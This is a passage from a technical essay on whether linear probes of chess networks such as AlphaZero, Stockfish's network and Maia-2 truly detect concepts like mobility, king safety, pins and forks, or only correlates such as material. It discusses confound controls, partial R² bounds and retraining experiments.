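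Litman applied the network's final step, which turns activations into move scores, to the activations at 18 points in the network, and did not train a concept probe. For each position, Litman recorded where the knight move's score first exceeded 2.5, a threshold Litman calls somewhat arbitrary.

In the second part, Litman edited the boards. Deleting the queen left a knight move that only gave check, and moving the king left one that only attacked the queen. The table gives the share of positions in which the score first crossed the threshold at block 5's attention layer:

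| | Attacks the queen | Does not attack the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Gives check | 92% | 70% |
| Does not give check | 32% | 6% |

Giving check raises the share by 60 or 64 percentage points, and attacking the queen by 22 or 26, depending on whether the other is present, so the effects are roughly additive. Litman also calculated the interaction from the move scores, and it was close to zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 near the end. Litman concluded that the network mostly builds a fork out of a check and a queen attack. The method can't rule out a separate representation of forks that doesn't affect move scores.

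Litman also tested whether block 5 is simply where the network settles on its best move. The second-best move crossed the threshold there in about 18 per cent of positions. The check-only move crossed it in about 70 per cent, even though it was the network's top choice in only 34 per cent.

Unlike moving the king, deleting the queen removes nine points of material and brings the position closer to an endgame, so part of the difference between 92 and 70 per cent could come from material or game phase. Moving the queen to a safe square would have been a cleaner edit, though it could still change mobility.

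Every move tested was a knight move, which Litman named as another confound. One attention head had looked like a fork detector because removing its output lowered the fork's score by almost 3 and moved the fork out of first place in 62 of 100 positions. But *Fork around and find out part 3* reports that removing it changed the scores of 250 pawn forks by an average of only +0.10. Litman dropped the fork-detector interpretation and now thinks the head grades knight moves, mainly by suppressing pointless ones. The two-by-two design couldn't have revealed this, because all four versions of the board used a knight.

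### Shuffling pieces with material fixed

Shuffling keeps the pieces and changes where they stand. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used this idea to probe an AlphaZero network that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One concept they probed for was the bridge, a pair of pieces that a player can always connect even if the opponent moves first.

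They generated 2,500 boards for each concept. For positive examples, they placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For negative examples, they matched the piece statistics but randomly scattered the pieces that would have formed the pattern. A probe that only counted pieces therefore couldn't distinguish the two classes.

Lovering and colleagues also trained probes on scrambled boards. They rearranged the cells' contents in the same way on every board, which preserved all the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. They then subtracted the scrambled probe's accuracy from the ordinary probe's. The difference was large for patterns connected to the board's edges and somewhat smaller for the others.

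A chess dataset could place the same set of pieces on random legal squares in each position. Material would stay constant, so any variation in mobility would come from placement. But random placement also leaves many pieces undefended and exposes kings, which could create new correlations between mobility, threats and king safety. Keeping the kings and pawns in place and shuffling only one or two other pieces would produce more natural boards, but mobility would vary less.

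### Reversing the usual correlation

The strongest test of a mobility probe is to train it on ordinary positions and then test it on positions where the side with more mobility has less material. Suppose White has one rook with 10 squares and Black has two rooks with one square each, and the other pieces contribute equally. Pleco's middlegame table gives White 32 points and Black −54, so White leads by 86 on mobility despite being a rook down. A probe that reads mobility will predict that White is more mobile, while one that has learned to use material as a substitute will predict that Black is.

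*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a similar reversal outside chess. A misleading feature appears in 10 per cent of positive examples and 90 per cent of negative ones in the training data, but in 80 per cent of positives and 20 per cent of negatives in the test data. A classifier that used only this feature would be right 90 per cent of the time in training and 20 per cent in the test.

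For numerical concepts, the effect depends on what the layer contains. The table gives the R² of probes trained on ordinary positions, where mobility and material correlate at 0.6, as in the earlier examples.

| What the probe reads | Ordinary positions (0.6) | Uncorrelated (0) | Reversed (−0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A noisy reading of mobility | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
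| A noisy reading and material | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Material | 0.36 | −0.36 | −1.08 |

When the correlation reverses, the mixed probe, which reads both, does much worse than the one with only the noisy reading. Apart from noise, the mixed probe's prediction is

0.39 × mobility + 0.37 × material.

If an edit raises mobility by one standard deviation and lowers material by one, a perfect mobility probe's prediction rises by 1, a material probe's falls by 0.6, and the mixed probe's rises by only 0.02 on average. In a reversed test alone, the mixed probe would seem to have almost no information about mobility. A two-by-two design would recover its weights of 0.39 on mobility and 0.37 on material, showing that it uses the two concepts about equally.

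A probe may score poorly on reversed positions because it gives too much weight to material, even if the network has the concept. The researcher can check by training a new probe on a decorrelated dataset. For the layer with both readings, the new probe gives material no weight and scores 0.50 on all three kinds of position.

### Testing the same concepts in Chess960

Chess960 is a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so memorised openings are little help. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* trains probes on standard chess and tests them on this variant. The standard positions come from six themes in the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions sorted by strategic theme. Experts labelled 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each theme.

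Besides the logistic regression and small neural network mentioned earlier, the researchers used a sparse concept vector similar to the ones in Schut and colleagues' study. The network they probed has 270 million parameters. The abstract describes a drop in accuracy of 10–20 per cent on Chess960. Subtracting the published accuracies gives these falls in percentage points:

| Theme | Concept vector | Logistic regression | Neural network |
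|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 6.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 8.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Centre control | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Knight outposts | 11.2 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 7.1 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 11.1 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

The drops average 7.6 points, and only 4 of the 18 reach 10 points. The abstract may refer to relative drops, but those range from 2 to 15 per cent, and 8 of the 18 are below 10 per cent.

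The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract concepts. Accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, so the overall decline is probably real, although the three methods use the same positions and so aren't independent evidence. The individual falls are much less certain. If a test uses 40 examples and 40 counterexamples, an accuracy of 72 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points.

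A change in the features that correlate with a concept could explain the decline, even if the network memorised nothing. In the standard test suite, knight outposts might tend to occur with a certain pawn structure or stage of the game. A probe that used those features would do worse on Chess960 if they were less correlated with outposts there. The researchers tried to match the two sets for complexity, but they don't describe matching them for material or game phase. The two sets also had different labellers, who may have applied the themes differently.

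Small samples may also explain another of their results. Logistic probes trained on standard chess did better on Chess960 than those trained on Chess960 itself, for all six themes. The researchers suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret. But their five-fold cross-validation leaves only about 192 Chess960 positions for training, including 32 examples of each theme, so the Chess960 probes may have had too little data. Because the standard-chess probes also worked on Chess960, part of what they learned seems to apply to both kinds of game.

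The network might also process unfamiliar boards less well. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size and tested it on boards unlike any in its training data:

| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than a side starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
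| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Random knights, with extra rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The figure for Chess960 starting positions exaggerates the problem, because many opening moves are about equally good. On Lichess, the network's ratings were similar in Chess960 (1571) and standard chess (1550). In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, however, it fell from third place in standard chess to fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network has learned the rules in a general way but adapts its strategy less well. Some loss of concept accuracy in Chess960 would be consistent with that conclusion, whether or not memorisation is the cause.

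Training the same probes on the board itself would help to distinguish these explanations. If their accuracy fell as much as that of the probes on the network, differences between the two sets of positions could explain the decline. A much smaller fall would suggest that the decline is due to the network.

### Linked concepts and unnatural boards

Some concepts are hard to separate even on a constructed board, as in McGrath and colleagues' example of a pinned queen. Suppose White has a rook on e1 and Black has a queen on e7 and a king on e8, with no other pieces between them. White can capture the queen, which is also pinned because moving it off the file would put the black king in check.

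An edit elsewhere on the board can avoid the problem. With a white king added on a1, a black rook added on h2, and White to move, White can still capture the queen. Moving the black rook to h1 pins the white rook to its king, so the white rook can no longer legally leave the first rank to take the queen. Neither king is in check in either position, and material is the same. However, the edit changes mobility and threats, and no edit can separate concepts linked by definition.

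McGrath and colleagues warn that changing the network's activations instead of the board might put the network into a state it never normally reaches, making its later computations incoherent.

Constructed boards can cause a milder version of the same problem. Cruz searched 4 million Lichess puzzles for a particular kind of position in which two different first moves each led to checkmate in two, found none, and made some by hand. Leela's network didn't always choose a checkmate, even on relatively simple boards. A mobility probe may fail on boards this unusual because the network processes them abnormally.

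Sensible moves don't guarantee that the activations are normal either. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe and then gave them boards that no game could produce. The models responded with ordinary legal moves, but probes at every layer perfectly distinguished impossible boards from possible ones. This may have been easy, since many impossible boards have the wrong number of Xs or Os.

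If all the positive examples were constructed and all the negatives came from real games, a probe could score well by detecting edited boards. Using the same editing procedure for both classes reduces this risk. A separate probe trained to predict high mobility from the type and size of the edit would show whether the edits still differ between the classes.

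## How much of each reported detection survives

Nobody appears to have published a partialled, matched or decorrelated score for any Stockfish concept in a chess network. There are only ordinary probe scores, some partial controls and a few experiments on neighbouring concepts. We can still draw some conclusions, because the lower bound from the section on partialling turns an ordinary score into a minimum partial R², given an estimate of how much the correlates explain.

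The table applies the bound to four possible probe scores. These are calculations, not published results.

| Probe's R² | Correlates explain 0.2 | Correlates explain 0.4 | Correlates explain 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 | Nothing guaranteed |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed |

A score of 0.90 is safe against almost any plausible correlate, but how much of a score of 0.50 survives depends heavily on how much the correlates explain. The bound guarantees a partial R² of at least p only if the correlates explain no more than (R² − p) / (1 − p) of the concept. For a probe that scores 0.75, it guarantees a partial R² of one half only if the correlates explain no more than half of the concept.

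McGrath and colleagues plot the probe scores for AlphaZero over layers and training steps. The other main set of probes for engine terms comes from *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023). They probed the small neural network in Stockfish 14.1 for the engine's handwritten terms, using linear regressions with an L2 penalty on 100,000 positions from a Leela Chess Zero dataset. They compared the network's input with the activations after its first hidden layer, and went no deeper because the network then splits into eight branches according to the number of pieces on the board.

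In the next table, a detection "survives" if no obvious correlate could produce most of its score. It is "weakened" if a control or a calculation removes much of the reason for claiming it, and "untested" if no published number is enough to tell either way.

| Concept | Reported result | Controls | Likeliest correlate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Predictable in AlphaZero once trained; high in every phase in Stockfish's network | Input, random labels, phase | Expected result | Survives |
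| Imbalance | Higher in AlphaZero's earlier layers than in its later ones | Input, random labels | Piece counts | Untested, apart from the bishop pair |
| Mobility | Above the input's score in Stockfish's network | Input | Lead in pieces, space | Untested |
| Space | Almost no gain over the input in Stockfish's network | Input | Mobility, number of pieces | Weakened in Stockfish's network, untested in AlphaZero |
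| King safety | Low in Stockfish's network | Input, phase | Attacking pieces, phase | Weakened in Stockfish's network, untested in AlphaZero |
| Threats | Low in Stockfish's network | Input, phase | Expected result, phase | Weakened in Stockfish's network, untested in AlphaZero |
| Total | Above 0.75 after ten layers in AlphaZero | Input, random labels | Material | Survives, but the positional part is untested |
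| Yes/no tactics | About 96% mean accuracy in Maia-2; pins well above baselines in another network | Vary by study | Which pieces stand where | Mixed |

### Material, imbalance and the total

Material is usually the suspected confound when another concept's score seems too high, but its own detection is hard to attribute to a confound. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) found that probes of Stockfish's network predicted material well in all eight bands of piece count, so the score can't come from distinguishing middlegames from endgames. The most obvious remaining confound is the game's expected result, since both networks learn to evaluate positions and the side with more material usually stands better.

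Another analysis in the same study limits how much that alternative can explain. Pálsson and Björnsson used Shapley values (see the section on multi-concept regression) to divide the variance of two evaluations, Stockfish's handwritten one and the neural network's, among the 13 handwritten terms.

| Term | Share of the handwritten evaluation | Share of the network's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
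| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| The other five terms together | 0.018 | 0.007 |

"Winnable" is an adjustment that shrinks the score in endings that are hard to win. The first column adds up to 1.00 because the handwritten evaluation is the sum of its terms. The second adds up to 0.75, which should equal the R² of a regression on all 13 terms, but Pálsson and Björnsson put that R² below 0.50. Whichever figure is right, material alone can't explain more of the network's evaluation than all the terms together. Correlation is symmetric, so a probe that read only the evaluation could not score above 0.75 for material, and perhaps not above 0.50.

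The first column also gives a rough answer to a question that the plots in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* left open, namely how much of the total comes from material. McGrath and colleagues report a score above 0.75 for the total after ten of AlphaZero's layers. If material explained 0.57 of the total in their positions, the minimum partial R² would be

(0.75 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.42.

On that assumption, AlphaZero's activations would explain at least two fifths of the variance that material doesn't explain. But the assumption is fragile. Shapley values split shared variance among the terms, so material alone probably explains more than 0.57 of the variance. If it explained 0.70, the lower bound would drop to 0.17. If imbalance and the winnable term also count as correlates, the combined share is about 0.80 and the bound becomes uninformative.

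The shares also come from Stockfish 14.1 and Leela's positions, while AlphaZero's score is based on Stockfish 8 and human games. Human games may well contain more lopsided positions, which would raise material's share. Running Stockfish 8 on a sample of ChessBase games and regressing its total on material would give a share that applies to AlphaZero's score, without needing a neural network.

This doesn't make the detection of the total false, because material is part of the total by definition. It is still unclear how well AlphaZero encodes the positional part of the total.

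Imbalance is hard to adjust for piece counts because Stockfish calculates it entirely from them. A flexible model would predict it perfectly from the counts, and partialling out that prediction would leave nothing to probe. A linear adjustment leaves only the part that depends on combinations, such as the bonus for having both bishops. The useful test is therefore whether a layer encodes the combinations as well as the counts. No one has published this test for AlphaZero, but retraining experiments on Stockfish's network, discussed later, give some evidence about the bishop pair, the most prominent of these combinations.

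### Mobility and space

In Stockfish's network, every concept's score rose from the input to the first hidden layer. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) take this as a sign that the network learns to represent the handwritten concepts. That conclusion is too strong for mobility, because the material score also rose, and that alone could have raised the mobility score.

The paper contrasts the winnable term with space. The winnable term is the second most important for the evaluation, and its probe scored more than four times as high after the first layer as on the input. Space has one of the smallest shares of the evaluation, and its probe score barely rose. Correlation with material could explain this contrast, even if the network did not selectively learn the more useful terms. The winnable adjustment shrinks the leader's advantage, so its sign depends on who is ahead, which depends mostly on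 material. A layer that encoded material more accurately and could distinguish endings would therefore also raise the winnable probe's score. A probe for space has less to gain from information about material, which would fit its flat result.

The flat result still weakens any claim that this network computes space. It doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which is far deeper and in which space gained weight late in the value regression.

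How much partial R² a mobility score in AlphaZero would guarantee depends on how strongly Stockfish's mobility term correlates with other terms such as space, and nobody has published that correlation. Slater's old correlation of 0.83 between mobility and control of space provides a pessimistic case. If it held for Stockfish's terms, space alone would explain 0.69 of the variance in mobility, and a probe score of 0.75 would guarantee a partial R² of only 0.20. If the correlates explained 0.36, as in the running example, the same score would guarantee 0.61.

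### King safety and threats

The reported scores for king safety and threats in Stockfish's network were low, so even weak correlates could account for most of them. Both scores were comparatively high early in the game and rose again in positions with five to eight pieces, counting kings and pawns. Splitting positions by piece count removes most of the influence of game phase, but it doesn't equalise material or the number of attackers, and how strongly those correlate with the two concepts may change from one band to the next.

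Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) think the network has learned its own measure of king safety, which is better than the handwritten formula's. They looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The formula often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately, and the network's evaluations of these attacks were more realistic. Their explanation seems likely, although positions chosen because the evaluations disagreed are bound to contain the formula's worst mistakes.

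Probes for the threats term did poorly, even though the network detected forks and upcoming promotions that the handwritten evaluation would need a search to find. A low score may therefore mean only that the engine's formula is a poor match for what the network has learned.

The linear probes may also have missed information that the networks held. In their 2024 study, Pálsson and Björnsson trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce a chess position from 768 numbers to 32. During training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at telling whether White had a queen, even though the same information in the reconstructed board stayed intact or improved. The 32 numbers must therefore have held the information in a form that the linear probe couldn't use. A small neural network used as a probe followed the trend correctly. Stockfish's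 network also compresses heavily, so its low linear probe scores for king safety and threats could understate how much information it holds about them.

The evidence for king safety is better in AlphaZero, where Kramnik's review of the games roughly matched the value regression on when king safety improved. But the games don't show whether AlphaZero encodes Stockfish's king safety formula, and a probe trained on AlphaZero to predict that formula's score could still be detecting the number of attacking pieces instead.

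Simpler definitions of king safety also have confounds. Jiao and colleagues count a king in Maia-2's positions as in danger if the opponent attacks at least five of the squares next to it. A king in the corner has only three neighbouring squares, so it never counts as in danger, even when it is about to be checkmated. A castled king on g1 has five, so the opponent must attack all of them, while a king away from the edge has eight. A probe could therefore do fairly well from the king's location alone.

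### Pins, forks and threatened squares

The most carefully controlled detection of a tactical concept is of pins against the king. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays without searching ahead. A linear probe on this network identified pins far better than the same probe did on the raw board, on an untrained network or with random labels.

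A linear probe on the raw board can't work out whether three pieces stand in a line, so the trained network must have computed something about the arrangement. But it might have computed something broader than a pin, since every pin requires a king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen to share a line. Suppose that 30 per cent of the positions without a pin also contain such an alignment. In a sample with equal classes, a detector of alignment alone would be right 85 per cent of the time and would beat all three baselines.

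After the prediction tests, the study tested whether the network uses the pin direction. Shifting the activations along that direction changed the network's estimate of who would win. As a placebo, the study then shifted them by the same amount along a direction for the broader concept of king alignment, and this had a larger effect. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so the pin direction was probably not a copy of the alignment direction. But if a related direction has a larger effect, the pin direction's effect on the output is weak evidence about pins in particular.

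The changes in the estimate also rarely altered the network's recommended move. The study measured the estimate by which range, or bucket, of winning chances the network chose, and shifting the estimate into the next bucket is much easier than changing the recommended move. The pin detection therefore survives the standard baselines, but the claim that the network uses a specific pin representation is weaker. Similarly, *Fork around and find out part 3* reinterpreted the supposed fork detector in Maia-3 as a grader of knight moves.

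High accuracy across many concepts can be less convincing than it looks. Jiao and colleagues trained probes for 172 yes/no concepts on Maia-2, and the probes' mean accuracy was 96.0 per cent after the first of the model's two transformer blocks and 95.9 per cent after the second, both about 0.92 on McGrath and colleagues' scale. The concepts include seven kinds of fork, ten kinds of pin and 23 features such as connected rooks, but 128 of them have the same form, each being true when one particular square holds a piece with more attackers than defenders.

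A square can't hold a threatened piece unless it holds a piece. Consider a probe that says "yes" whenever an enemy piece stands on the square. It gets every positive example right, and it fails only on negatives where the piece is safe. A side has at most 16 pieces and pawns on 64 squares, so an average square holds one of them in at most 25 per cent of positions. With equal classes and randomly chosen negatives, this probe's accuracy, averaged over all squares, is therefore at least

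100 − 25/2 = 87.5 per cent.

It does better as pieces leave the board:

| Pieces and pawns on the side in question | Average accuracy from occupancy alone |
|---|---|
| 16 | 87.5% |
| 12 | 90.6% |
| 8 | 93.8% |

If the probes for threat concepts match the overall mean accuracy of 96 per cent, they make 57 per cent fewer mistakes than the occupancy shortcut when each side has 12 pieces and pawns. So they probably detect something about attackers and defenders. But their accuracy should be compared with the shortcut's, which is about 90 per cent, rather than with 50 per cent, and the type of piece on the square could explain some of the remaining gap.

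Jiao and colleagues were mainly interested in another finding, that changing the rating of the players Maia-2 imitates barely affected the probes. The average standard deviation across the 11 rating levels was 0.57 percentage points per concept, and probes trained at one level and tested at another were still about 95.5 per cent accurate. The researchers take this as evidence that the network keeps its chess knowledge when it plays like a novice.

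Probes that read only piece placement would be just as stable, because the board is the same at every level. The network's design also favours stability, because its first stage processes the board without receiving the rating, and the later blocks add to that stage's output instead of replacing it.

Better evidence for their conclusion comes from an experiment that doesn't use concept probes. They retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, on positions where the network blunders at low ratings. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. A final layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0 per cent. The low-rated activations must contain enough information to find the move, but it is less clear whether that information takes the form of the listed concepts.

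Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each of 71 concepts, and in every rating band except the lowest, these layers did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Amplifying the features most associated with a concept raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent for random features. Both results suggest some specialisation. But positions sorted by concept also differ in their pieces and game phase, and a feature can be associated with a concept because it tracks something correlated with that concept.

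*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* found, by contrast, that probes for many concepts did better on networks that imitate stronger human players. The two findings may be compatible, since Maia-2 uses the same weights at every rating, whereas a network trained only on weaker players' moves may be less likely to learn to compute some concepts.

### One correlate, many profiles

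The concepts probed in AlphaZero become predictable at different points in training and in different layers. This is a good partial answer to all these doubts, because if every probe were detecting the same correlate, such as material, their scores should rise and fall together.

A short derivation shows how strong this reply is. Suppose that a layer's activations are linearly related to a concept only through one correlate. Let r be the correlation between the concept and the correlate, and let M be the R² with which a linear probe predicts the correlate from that layer. The best score for the concept is then

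R² = r² × M.

The value of r depends only on the positions, and McGrath and colleagues used the same positions for every layer and training step, so only M can change. If M doubles from one layer to another, the score of every concept that depends on this correlate doubles too. Two such concepts must therefore peak in the same layer.

AlphaZero's scores don't follow this rule. The material difference became easier to predict in deeper layers while imbalance became harder, so a single correlate can't explain both trends. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports a similar spread in human-like networks, where probes for simpler concepts did best in early layers and complex concepts emerged later.

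The formula can also be used to test a particular pair of concepts. If a mobility probe detects only material, and mobility and material correlate at 0.6, the mobility score must be 0.36 times the material score in every layer and at every training step. Any layer where the ratio is clearly higher contains other information that predicts mobility. The test requires only the two existing sets of scores and the correlation between the concepts in the probed positions.

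The reply fails if there are two correlates. Suppose an early layer represents only correlate A and a late layer only correlate B. One concept correlates at 0.7 with A and 0.3 with B, and another correlates at 0.3 with A and 0.7 with B. Between the layers, the first concept's score falls from 0.49 to 0.09 and the second's rises from 0.09 to 0.49. The two concepts have opposite profiles, although neither layer represents either concept. For AlphaZero, A could be the piece counts and B the network's developing estimate of who will win.

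Nonlinear versions of one quantity can confound a linear probe in the same way as correlated concepts. For example, material in middlegames and material in endings may become available in different layers, and a linear probe would treat them as two correlated quantities.

With k correlates, each concept's score is a weighted sum of at most k(k + 1)/2 basic profiles. There is one profile for each correlate, showing how well the layer predicts it, and one for each pair, showing how the two predictions vary together. Two correlates therefore allow three profiles, and four allow ten. McGrath and colleagues have more than a hundred concepts, so one could check whether ten profiles reproduce all the scores. If they didn't, the four correlates material, space, king safety and phase could not fully explain the scores. Sampling noise and the L1 penalty would make the result less clear, and the check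 would work only for concepts scored by R².

Profiles are also a limited guide to where a network uses a concept. In the pin study, the probe did best at a different layer from the one where shifting the activations had the most effect. The same was true of a much smaller network of the same kind, with 9 million parameters.

### Retraining the network without the concept

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) ran the most direct test of whether a probe's score depends on learning. They trained Stockfish 15.1's neural network from scratch several times, each time leaving out every training position in which one chosen concept was true. They then had each altered network play 9,000 games against the normal one, and probed both.

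They measured the damage in Elo points, the usual scale for playing strength. A deficit of 31.6 points corresponds to scoring 45.5 per cent against the stronger side.

| Concept left out | Loss in Elo | Probe accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 | Clearly lower |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 | Clearly lower |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 | Similar |
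| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 | Similar |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 | Similar |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 | Similar |

The networks in the last four rows were never trained on a position in which the concept was true, yet probes detected the concept about as well in them as in the normal network. The probes must have been using information that the network carries anyway, most likely the locations and numbers of the pieces. A good score for these concepts is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything specific from examples of them. The same problem could affect every study in this section.

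For the queen and bishop concepts, training on the relevant positions made the concept easier to predict, so part of the original score reflected learning. A network trained without examples of a bishop-pair advantage also undervalued the second bishop, and one trained without examples of a queen advantage valued a queen at about half a pawn less. These results are the best available evidence that a chess network learns part of what Stockfish's imbalance term measures.

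Pálsson and Björnsson also asked whether a concept's probe accuracy predicts how much it matters for playing strength. In the normal network, the two had a correlation of 0.69 for linear probes and 0.73 for neural ones. Probe accuracy was nearly identical for the bishop pair and knight pair concepts, but losing the bishop pair concept lowered Elo more than twice as much. The fall in accuracy after retraining correlated more strongly with importance, at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for neural ones. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024), a thesis that includes both studies, describes the link between probe results and importance as only moderate.

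Even that may be optimistic, because with six concepts a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and 0.69 and 0.73 fall short. When Pálsson and Björnsson predicted each concept's Elo loss from the other five, linear probe accuracy gave an average error of 9.6 points. Guessing the mean of the other five losses would give an error of 10.2, which is only slightly worse. Using the fall in a linear probe's accuracy after retraining reduced the error to 5.7 points, while subtracting the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network raised it to 10.5.

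All six concepts depend only on which pieces are on the board and where they stand. The experiment provides no direct evidence about mobility or king safety. The same design would be difficult to apply to those concepts because they are numerical, so there is no set of positions in which either is simply present.

Correlated concepts also make the Elo losses harder to interpret. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that leaving out a concept may harm the network by removing other valuable concepts that tend to accompany it. When only one side has a queen, that side is usually far ahead, or the opponent has several other pieces in return. Removing these positions from training therefore also removes examples of large material leads and unusual exchanges, and the 31.6-point loss includes the effect of losing those as well.

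The condition with five pawns on dark squares is somewhat reassuring, because leaving out an arbitrary group of positions did no measurable damage. A stricter control would leave out the same number of positions, with similar differences in material but without the concept. Pálsson has published the code for these studies, so another researcher could build on it to add that control or a regression on piece counts.
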